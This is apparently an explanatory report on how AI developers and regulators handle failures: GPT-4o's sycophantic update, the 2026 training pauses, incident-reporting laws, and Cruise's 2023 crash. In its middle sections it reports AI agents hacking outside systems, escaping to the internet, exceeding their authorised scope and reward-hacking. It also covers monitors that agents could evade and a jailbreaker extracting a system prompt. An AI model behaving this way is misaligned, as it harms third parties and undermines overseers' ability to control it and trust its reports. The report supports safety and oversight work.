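OpenAI gave more weight to good metrics than to a few testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial was a weak check for flattery because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had helped train the model. If people tend to reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will do well in such a trial.

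OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but the company's launch tests did not check for it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had deployed a model with goals so different from the ones it wanted.

OpenAI reversed the update quickly. It monitored the new version over the weekend and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults. The episode lasted about five days.

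The quick change to the prompt made it harder for outsiders to find the cause. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the updated model's prompt and compared it with the one in use after the rollback, looking for wording that could have caused the flattery. But OpenAI had changed the prompt to contain the problem, so a difference between the two versions does not show that the original wording caused it.

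The software developer Simon Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first account "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good review of a service outage. Even the second account reports no experiment in which OpenAI removed the changes one at a time, so its explanation remains a plausible early assessment.

OpenAI said it would now block a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the user trials looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let some users volunteer to try updates early, and announce even subtle updates with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

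### Whether distribution shift explains the GPT-4o failure

This failure probably happened because training rewarded the wrong behaviour, and distribution shift explains little of it. After the rollback, the same people kept using ChatGPT for much the same purposes, and the older model gave them more balanced answers. If unfamiliar questions had been the main cause, the rollback would probably have helped much less. Collecting a wider range of questions would not have corrected what training rewarded.

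However, OpenAI said that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus of its safety work. Excessive support for somebody who wants to stop taking a medicine could be far more dangerous than excessive praise for a poem. In terms of the earlier rule for pausing, the update raised the failure rate $r$, and the change in use raised the average harm per failure $h$.

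### The pauses of 2026

The pauses of 2026 followed cases in which AI agents took actions that nobody had authorised, mostly during testing and training, rather than wrong answers to unfamiliar questions from the public. OpenAI describes its summer pauses in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives its own account in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Most of the suspended training was reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model practises tasks, often with software tools, and receives a reward for success.

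The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement on restarting after the September pause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company is holding back. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, had reported in September that this model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

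| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | How long | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | Agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Better-protected research systems and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, largest planned RL run | The same incident, and signs that a coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities | The run itself | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
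| Anthropic, cybersecurity tests | Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests | Outside tests of unreleased models, and briefly internal ones | Both had resumed by 31 August | Better isolation, live monitoring and agreed practices for outside testers |
| Anthropic, RL training | The same incidents | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August | New monitoring, and a manual review of some environments |
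| OpenAI, September | A research model used a configuration error to reach the internet | RL training and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days, until 1 October | OpenAI's confidence that it had additional safeguards |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | A public release planned for October | Still held back on 18 November | Meeting OpenAI's safety standards |

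Accounts differ on when the September pause began. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, dates the decision to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites over the summer. OpenAI's figure of 11 days implies that the pause began on 20 September.

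OpenAI had also paused internal use of a model built for long tasks. According to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff with limited access saw new kinds of failure that the pre-release tests had missed, and the company built new tests from those failures.

Anthropic had also intervened in its training before the July incidents. In February it discarded three days of RL training on its Mythos Preview model, which had learned to earn rewards without doing the tasks properly. One sign was that the model wrote notes to "the reviewer" even when the task hadn't mentioned one. Anthropic went back to a copy saved before the behaviour appeared and changed the training tasks. The model was still in development, so the rollback took nothing away from users.

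In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its RL environments, the simulated settings where models practise, for about a month. Its staff had been creating environments faster than they could check them. During the freeze, they flagged faults in more than 10% of the environments in use, such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could get by cheating. Separately, the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring and set conditions for each team to meet before returning to its usual work.

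### How much the pauses slowed

Not all of these measures halted AI development. During the August pause, OpenAI continued work on its customer products and smaller training runs, according to Fortune (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI cut the computing power for Astra-class models by about 59% in the week after it imposed extra restrictions on them. Computing power for its other models rose by about 17%, which offset most of the cut because those models already had a much larger share. A pause that covers one model can therefore shift research to other models without slowing the company much.

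Moving a paused model's chips to other projects may not matter for safety if the other models are less dangerous. OpenAI's restrictions were meant to keep Astra out of poorly protected research systems, and they could do that even if the freed chips went to another project. But such a pause gives society little extra time to prepare for more capable models, so a company should say whether it is pausing to limit the danger from one model or to provide that time.

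The pauses still took time and money. OpenAI says its new security work delayed research and was very expensive, and that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Outside experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

### What carries over to errors on unfamiliar inputs

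Stopping a training run is easier to justify than switching off a hospital's sepsis alerts. Nobody treats patients with a half-trained model, so stopping the run doesn't force a switch to a fallback that might harm them, and the developer bears most of the loss. The companies' willingness to pause training is therefore weak evidence that they would withdraw a model that millions of people depend on.

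The causes differ too. Anthropic's tests were unusual in that the instructions said Claude had no internet access when it did, and one fictional target shared its name with a real website. The company says this setup contributed to the incidents. But its preliminary investigation points to two other faults: Claude may have interpreted evidence of a real network in a way that let it keep believing it was in a simulation, and it was willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

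Anthropic suspects that flawed training environments encouraged this behaviour. To test this, it trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations, this model tried to break out of its test system and attack other computers. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. The result supports the suspicion but does not prove what caused the real incidents, because flawed environments made up far more of the experiment's training than of ordinary training. Anthropic also says that cheating in training is not the only cause. Still, as with GPT-4o, the leading explanation concerns what training rewarded, so adding more unusual examples alone might not fix much.

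The procedures are easier to transfer than the diagnosis. OpenAI's monitoring software now alerts staff when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, so the burden of proof is on whoever wants to continue. Anthropic had no such rule, and its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, which kept the flawed environments in use for longer. A hospital could apply OpenAI's rule to a suspect scanner by having radiologists take over its images unless someone rules out a fault by a set time.

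Both companies also built tests from their incidents. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack and tested whether models would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model run without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. Anthropic says its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment this severe, and it has since added an impossible, badly configured hacking task to them. Such tests can show whether a repair fixed a known failure, but the next failure may happen in a different way. Less than three weeks after OpenAI published Astra's result, one of OpenAI's research models reached the internet through the configuration error.

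That September incident happened about three weeks after OpenAI had declared its new requirements met and restarted its largest run, so meeting those requirements had not closed every gap. During the second pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its research systems. The agents escaped from isolated environments and reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws before restarting on 1 October. It also says it found no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors, but this does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit or that its monitors would detect.

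Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

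### Promises to pause, and the problem of rivals

A company can commit in advance to pausing under certain conditions, so that it doesn't have to decide after an incident, when stopping is most inconvenient. Anthropic promised to pause training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but it withdrew that promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

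The argument for this change is that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If the most careful company pauses alone to improve its safeguards, it falls behind its rivals, and the most advanced models then come from companies that take fewer precautions. The careful company also loses income and influence, and with them some of its ability to study the risks of the newest systems.

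Whether a developer loses its lead by pausing depends on the length of the pause and the size of the lead. A company three months ahead can stop for 11 days and stay in front, but a month-long pause would erase a two-week lead. The risk of being overtaken is therefore a much stronger argument against a long pause than against a short one.

Critics can reply that such a promise was supposed to hold up under competitive pressure. Companies have the most reason to cut corners when their rivals are close, and a promise that applies only to a company with a clear lead gives no protection then. Anthropic would also be judging its own lead, with a commercial interest in the answer. If every company reasons this way, each can cite the others as its reason to continue, even if all of them would prefer to slow down.

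The pauses of summer 2026 are relevant to this dispute but do not settle it. Both companies stopped some of their most important work for weeks without waiting for a general agreement, so individual companies can manage short pauses. But these pauses were partial, and they came after embarrassing incidents, when each company had its own reasons to secure its systems. They also had a limited purpose. Anthropic told Axios that its training pauses were meant to give it time to install live monitoring and strengthen isolation (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). Neither company has shown that it would stop for a year while a rival overtook it.

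In August, Anthropic called for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to control its pace. This would weaken the objection about rivals, because a company could check that its competitors had slowed down too. It would also require governments to take part, but President Trump said in September that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", the Los Angeles Times reported.

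A company can meanwhile make narrower promises that do not depend on its rivals. OpenAI's 30-minute rule, for example, specifies the alarm, who responds and what they must do. The Model Spec's warning against sycophancy specified none of these in April 2025, and it did not stop the launch. OpenAI has since proposed a broader requirement. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any RL run on a frontier model. The goal is a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power use safety cases, and OpenAI admits that AI developers cannot yet match the rigour of those industries.

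By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before public release. It also said it should train its frontier models without live internet access. Its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the organisation, which wants to continue, still makes the final judgement about when to resume.

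## Reporting to authorities: what must be reported, by whom and how soon

A developer can decide when to resume a paused training run, but the law may require it to report what went wrong to the authorities. Makers of cars and medical devices have had such duties for decades, and developers of the largest AI models now have some too. A death or injury triggers most of these duties, so they suit crashes better than errors on unfamiliar inputs, which may not have hurt anyone yet and may take weeks to explain.

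### The main duties

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of duties protecting fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" | Set by member states; €15 million or 3% of turnover where the EU's AI Office enforces the Act |
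| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model "with systemic risk" | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturer | Incident that led, or might have led, to death or a serious decline in health | 15 days; 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline; 2 for a serious public health threat | Set by member states |
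| California's SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation, for developers with revenue above $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developer of frontier models | Safety incident | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US vehicle defect rule, 49 CFR Part 573 | Vehicle manufacturer | Its decision that a safety defect exists | 5 working days | About $139 million for a related series of violations (2025 figure) |
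| NHTSA's crash-reporting order, as amended in June 2025 | Makers and operators of cars with automated driving or advanced driver assistance | Crash while the system was on, or shortly after | 5 days for serious crashes; monthly for minor crashes of driverless cars | As for vehicle defects |
| US medical-device rule, 21 CFR Part 803 | Manufacturer and hospital | Death or serious injury; for manufacturers, also a dangerous malfunction | Manufacturer 30 days, or 5 working days for urgent remedies; hospital 10 working days | Civil or criminal penalties |

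National authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report, according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year of enforcement. He thinks the bigger risk for a company is an order to stop using a system until it can prove compliance.

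### Europe's delayed duty

Article 73 contains the AI Act's main reporting duty, but it applies to little yet. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the duty's start date as 2 August 2026, but the duty covers only high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Those rules apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to products such as medical devices and lifts. Until the relevant date, a provider can argue that it has no high-risk system to report on.

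Many existing systems may stay outside the Act for longer. The rules apply to a system already on the market when they start only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that regulators will judge this by type and model. A developer could therefore keep an old model outside the Act by making only small repairs, even if a redesign would fix the fault better.

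Article 73 does not apply to cars. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* explains that the Act leaves motor vehicles, aircraft and trains mainly to their own sector laws. The Omnibus moved machinery into the same group.

Article 73 also required the European Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission announced a draft on 26 September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025) and two months later still listed the guidance as in preparation.

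The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as examples of incidents or malfunctions. It also counts indirect harm, as when a wrong risk score leads a doctor to overlook a condition. The test is whether the harm would probably not have happened without the error. Investigators may be unable to judge this early on, for example because a patient with an aggressive cancer might have died even if the model had flagged it.

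The deadline is ambiguous in such cases. The 15 days start when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the serious incident, but an event is a serious incident only if the AI system led to the harm. A provider that has not found the link could claim that the 15 days have not started. This claim is harder to make after a death, because under the Act the provider must then report as soon as it suspects a link. For other harm, it must report once a link is reasonably likely. It can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.

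After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. According to the draft, the rule against altering the system before informing the authorities can cover updating software, changing configurations, modifying logs and overwriting training data. Quick containment is still possible. A hospital can send its scans to radiologists without altering the model, and the Act requires the provider to inform the authorities before changing the system but not to wait for their permission.

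### The missed scan in two hospitals

If the hospital network in the invented example were in Europe and the missed diagnosis had seriously harmed the patient, Article 73 would probably not require a report, even after August 2028. For AI systems that are medical devices, it covers only breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination. The Commission's first example of indirect harm, a doctor misled by an AI analysis of a medical image, would therefore usually fall outside the duty the draft explains.

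The Medical Device Regulation applies instead. The developer, as the manufacturer, must report once it establishes that its model caused the harm or that this is reasonably possible. If it is unsure whether the incident is reportable, it must still report by the deadline. This suits an out-of-distribution error much better than the AI Act's test, because the developer does not have to finish its investigation first. The regulation does not require the hospital to report, but it does require member states to encourage reports from health workers and patients, and some national laws go further.

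In the United States, the hospital itself must tell the manufacturer within 10 working days of learning that a device may have contributed to a serious injury. If the patient has died, it must also tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The manufacturer then has 30 days to report to the FDA. Both reports describe the event, the device and the patient. Ten working days is two weeks, so a 14-day review begun on the day of discovery would end at about the time the hospital's report was due.

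The duties change if a radiologist notices the miss the same afternoon and the patient comes to no harm.

| | Patient seriously harmed | Radiologist catches the error in time |
|---|---|---|
| European hospital | The developer reports within 15 days, or 10 if the patient died. National law may also require a report from the hospital. | The developer reports if the error might have led to serious harm. |
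| American hospital | The hospital tells the developer within 10 working days, and the developer tells the FDA. | The developer reports a malfunction that would probably cause serious harm if it happened again. The hospital need not tell anyone. |

In both countries, the developer must report the near miss but may never hear of it. The American hospital can report it voluntarily, but its staff have already solved the immediate problem, and reporting takes time and exposes a mistake.

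A single miss may not count as a malfunction. The FDA's rule defines a malfunction as a failure to meet the device's performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended, and no developer promises to catch every case. The hospital learned that the model was missing too many patients only by re-reading all the new scanner's images. The reporting rules mostly cover single events, whereas an out-of-distribution weakness often shows up only in the error rate. The Medical Device Regulation partly addresses this by requiring manufacturers to report significant increases in less serious incidents, but someone still has to count them.

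### Near misses on the road

The US vehicle defect rule covers near misses more fully, because its trigger is a defect rather than an injury. Although Waymo's flooded car in San Antonio was empty, the company had to report within five working days of deciding that its software had a safety defect. It decided on Friday 24 April 2026 and, according to NHTSA, reported on 1 May, the last day allowed. A defect report must give the number of vehicles that may have the fault, a description of the fault and its remedy, and a chronology of the events behind the decision. Outsiders can use the chronology to see how long Waymo took to act after discovering a problem.

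However, the reporting deadline usually runs from the manufacturer's own decision. Waymo decided on its school-bus recall 71 days after it recorded the first known violation. NHTSA can penalise a manufacturer that should have decided sooner, but the agency has to learn of the fault first. In this case, it learned of several of the incidents from Austin's school district. Its crash-reporting order did not cover them because the cars had illegally passed buses without hitting anything.

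California revised its rules for driverless vehicles in April 2026. The earlier rules required companies to report collisions within 10 days. From July 2026, police can also issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. This means a school-bus violation can leave an official record even without a crash, if an officer sees it or has evidence of it.

A report filed on time can still mislead the regulator if it is incomplete. Cruise paid penalties over a 2023 crash report that omitted the most serious part of the event.

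### General-purpose models

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The Act defines "serious incident" only for AI systems, meaning finished applications, not for the models inside them. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 leaves serious incidents involving models to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show compliance.

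act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out the Code's deadlines. A provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It can report similar incidents together if it meets the deadline for the earliest. The Code also asks for an analysis of the causes, including the inputs that contributed to the harmful output, so a good report would help to show whether the model had met something unfamiliar.

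OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was the first major test of the EU AI Act's reporting rules. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, note that OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office. They argue that the law required this report but might not require one for future incidents. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

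California's SB 53 requires reports for a much narrower set of incidents. The law's "critical safety incidents" include harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). A catastrophic risk must involve events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also lists a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. This last category does not require an injury, so it can cover some near misses, but it concerns deception by the model rather than mistakes on unfamiliar inputs.

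If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose when a question uses an old-fashioned unit, and one patient dies, a provider following the EU's Code would have 10 days to report it. California's SB 53 would probably not require a report, because one death from bad advice is neither a catastrophe nor a loss of control. OpenAI's sycophantic update is not on SB 53's list of reportable incidents either. New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline to 72 hours but is also concerned mainly with catastrophic harm, so it will do little about errors that harm people one at a time.

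The Californian report is also short. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. None of these fields covers the model version or the input, so two developers could report the same weakness without anyone noticing that the cases were related.

### When the developer never hears

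Because a developer can report only the incidents it knows about, the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to tell the provider immediately about a serious incident, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The Commission's draft interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties. But the Omnibus postponed the part of the Act that contains this rule, and the rule applies only once the deployer has recognised a serious incident, so it would not cover a hospital that attributes a missed diagnosis to bad luck.

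If a company doesn't report a problem, other people sometimes can. Help Net Security describes a complaints tool through which anyone can report a suspected breach to the AI Office, though not anonymously. Staff and contractors with inside knowledge have an anonymous channel. Companies that build products on another firm's general-purpose model can complain about that firm, for instance if it withholds information it owes them. In California, members of the public can also report critical safety incidents. These channels depend on someone suspecting a breach or a dangerous failure, which a patient who receives a false "healthy" result has no reason to do.

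### How broad the duty should be

The argument for reporting near misses is that they reveal a fault sooner. Suppose a fault in a model injures one patient a year across all the hospitals that use the model, and staff catch another 20 errors a year before they cause harm. If these events happen at random, an authority that hears only about injuries will wait a year on average for its first report. If it also hears about every near miss, the average wait falls to 17 days. Even if staff report only one near miss in ten, the average wait is about four months.

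The main opposing argument, given in the European Commission's draft, is that without a filter for serious incidents, authorities could receive a stream of reports that call for no action. Reading them takes time, and screening errors can lead to needless investigations and leave dangerous faults undetected. Suppose an authority receives 10,000 reports a year and 100 of them reveal a dangerous fault. If its first screening picks out 90 of those but also 5% of the rest, staff will investigate 585 reports, about 85% of which reveal no dangerous fault. The ten faults that the screening missed may go unnoticed until someone is injured.

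Near misses are also hard to define. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) identifies the uniform assessment of serious incidents as a problem, and near misses are harder to judge because someone has to imagine the harm that did not happen. A strict company could report a hundred times as often as a lax one with the same product and look far more dangerous. The law firm Latham & Watkins reads the examples in the Commission's draft as a sign that the Commission wants a broad scope even for serious incidents.

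Legal exposure also makes companies cautious about reporting. A record of near misses can help an injured person's lawyers show that the company knew about a fault before the injury. To reduce this fear, the FDA's rule states that a report is not an admission that the device caused harm. US aviation goes further. Pilots report near misses to NASA, which does not regulate them, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within 10 days. That protection makes more sense for an individual's honest mistake than for a company that reports the same fault every month and leaves its system running.

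Incident reports filed under SB 53 are exempt from California's public records law, and from 2027 the state will publish only an anonymised, combined summary each year. This secrecy may make developers more candid, but a hospital that uses a model could not tell from the summary whether that model was involved. By contrast, vehicle defect reports are public, and much of what outsiders know about Waymo's failures comes from them.

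Nobody has good evidence on which design works best for AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no comprehensive earlier analysis of when particular designs are appropriate, and as of July 2025 only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. Experience with cars and medical devices supports requiring reports of more than just injuries, but not of every odd output. A workable trigger would be an error that would probably have caused serious harm if nobody had caught it, which is close to the FDA's rule for malfunctions. The deploying organisation sees the error first, so it would have to tell the developer. Both could group repeated cases into one report to limit paperwork, as the EU's Code allows. They could also include the model version and the type of input so that authorities can match cases from different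 places.

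## Telling the people affected and the public

A report to the authorities may never reach the patient whose scan the model misread, other hospitals using the same model, or the developers of similar models. The organisation has to tell these people separately, usually before it knows exactly what went wrong.

### What a useful account contains

The hospital network in the invented example could send a first notice the day it discovers the error and an update once radiologists have re-read the scans.

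| Part | First notice | Update |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The model missed a serious condition on one scan | It missed nine of 30 patients with the condition |
| Who is affected | One patient, and possibly others scanned on the new machine | Nine patients, all of whom the hospital has contacted |
| What is known and unknown | The condition is visible on the scan; the cause is unknown | The new contrast setting contributed; some of the nine might have been missed on any scanner |
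| Failure class | Possibly all scans from the new machine | Scans with this contrast setting, perhaps at other hospitals too |
| Interim restriction | Radiologists read every scan from the new machine | The same |
| Remedy | Not yet chosen | The developer is testing a separate threshold |
| Next account | In 14 days | On a stated date, with the test results |

An organisation that admits it doesn't know the cause can name one later without contradicting itself. Giving a date for the next update also makes the first account easier to correct, because readers already expect it to change.

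Describing the class of failure lets other people judge whether they should worry. For example, if a hospital reports that its model misread a patient's scan because of a particular contrast setting, another hospital can check its own scanners the same day. Reporting only that the model misread one patient's scan wouldn't help the other hospital.

### Who needs which details

The injured patient should hear first, in person, from someone who can answer medical questions. They need to know what the model missed, whether the delay has changed their treatment or prognosis, and what happens next. They also need an apology, a named contact and information about compensation.

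It's harder to decide when to tell everyone else who had a scan on the new machine. On the first day, about 3,000 people might be affected, and eight of them have an undiagnosed condition. A letter to all of them would worry roughly 370 people for each one it helped. If radiologists can re-read the scans within a week, the hospital could reasonably wait and contact the eight directly. If re-reading them will take three months, it should write to everyone now, so that people with symptoms can come back sooner.

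Other customers need to know which model version and settings were involved, how to check whether they have the same problem, and what to switch off in the meantime. Getting this information quickly matters more to them than getting a full explanation.

Other developers need to know how the error happened in enough detail to test their own systems for it. They can wait for this explanation until the review is finished, but a general statement that "image quality affected performance" would be too vague to help them.

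The public needs to know whether the system is still running, how often it may fail and who decided that this was acceptable.

### What an organisation may withhold

Patients' names and medical records should stay private. Until customers have a fix, an organisation may also withhold details that would help someone exploit a weakness. For example, publishing the exact hidden instructions behind EchoLeak while Copilot was still vulnerable would have helped attackers. This reason for withholding details rarely applies to errors on unusual inputs, since an attacker gains little from knowing that a contrast setting hides tumours.

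Each of these reasons can also be an excuse. A company can cite privacy when it could simply remove the names, or call a fact a trade secret because it is embarrassing. Lawyers may advise silence during a lawsuit, but advice against speculating about blame doesn't justify hiding a danger that is still present. To limit this, an organisation can state what kind of information it has left out, why, and when it expects to release it. Readers can then judge whether the reason justifies everything left out.

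### Cruise's crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, which was majority-owned by General Motors (GM). The driverless car ran over her, stopped, and then drove on for about 20 feet with her underneath. Cruise (2024) released two investigations it had commissioned: a review of its disclosures by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

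According to Exponent, the woman landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The software had tracked her correctly as she walked but lost track of her as she tumbled. The car had slowed from 19.1 to only 18.6 mph by the time it hit her. Exponent thinks a human driver would probably have hit her too.

Cruise's software then misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact. It determined the point of impact from the object's last recorded position, and just before the collision the car's lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser light, had detected only the woman's raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The car would have made an emergency stop if the software had classified the collision as frontal, but the software was designed to pull over after a side impact.

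The car stood still for less than a tenth of a second before moving off, and reached 7.7 mph. It was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stayed, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge. It made its final stop only after the software detected that one wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. A side camera had the woman's legs in view throughout, but the software never recognised that a person was there. Exponent says an attentive human would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

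The sequence was very unusual, but Exponent found that the root cause was the car mistaking the collision for a side impact, rather than a shortage of similar training data. The day after the crash, safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly called the crash an "edge case", and he and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify grounding the fleet. Cruise's recall report a month later described a wider class of failures, which could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path, however the person got there.

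### What Cruise showed and said

The first news reports blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. Cruise had video that proved them wrong, and its leaders became preoccupied with correcting the story. Shortly after midnight, communications staff who did not yet know about the dragging drafted a line for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after hitting the woman.

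At 3:45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues that the car had moved with the woman underneath. Staff discussed this at a 6 a.m. meeting of more than 100 people, and at 6:28 they received a link to a 45-second video showing it. Senior leaders then considered changing the company's public statement. According to one person Quinn Emanuel interviewed, they decided that editing it would hurt Cruise's credibility. Staff kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had come to a complete stop, and CNBC, ABC News and Engadget published versions of that account.

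Cruise also began briefing officials that morning. What each audience learned depended largely on whether the video played properly.

| Audience | Video on 3 October | What Cruise said about the dragging | How the audience found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | The full version, but it kept cutting out | Nothing in the meeting or in its first two written reports | From the full video, which Cruise sent that afternoon |
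| California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Probably the full version, with faults; the DMV says it ended at the first stop | Nothing | From another government agency |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials | The full version, several times, without faults | Confirmed it when they asked | In the meeting |
| California Public Utilities Commission | None; the two sides dispute whether Cruise offered it | Nothing by phone; a written answer on 19 October mentioned pulling over but not the dragging | Cruise supplied the full video on 19 October |
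| Reporters | A version that ended at the impact | Nothing | From a local politician, whom Forbes quoted on 6 October |

Cruise had planned to play the video and wait for questions. Notes from its preparation for the NHTSA meeting show that a senior lawyer considered the car's movement the "biggest issue candidly", but nobody raised it when the video failed. Even when the video worked, it was a poor way to convey the movement. Some people at the DMV meeting told Quinn Emanuel that officials had looked away in shock.

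Cruise had another chance to disclose the dragging in its written report that afternoon, because NHTSA's rules required the report to describe what happened before, during and after the crash. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted it and sent it to colleagues for approval. They included two lawyers who did know, but nobody added the dragging. In its follow-up report a week later, Cruise stated that there were no updates. It did not include the dragging until 3 November, after GM had pressed it to do so.

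Vogt reportedly wanted to show reporters only a short clip, partly to avoid displaying the woman's injuries. That was a fair reason to withhold footage, but Cruise could have protected her privacy and still disclosed the most important fact by writing that the car had pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath.

Cruise later withheld other details as confidential business information. The public copy of Exponent's analysis omits the car's hardware and software versions and even the titles of most of its tables. Other companies can learn from it that a car's software may mistake a hidden body for a side impact, but it lacks much of the detail they would need to compare their own systems with Cruise's.

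### Whether Cruise meant to mislead

Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people, reviewed more than 205,000 documents and concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. The firm thought Cruise was unlikely to have sent NHTSA the full video while trying to hide it from the DMV. It blamed poor leadership, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. But the firm was working for Cruise and GM, and it did not interview the regulators. It also recorded second-hand accounts of staff being relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging.

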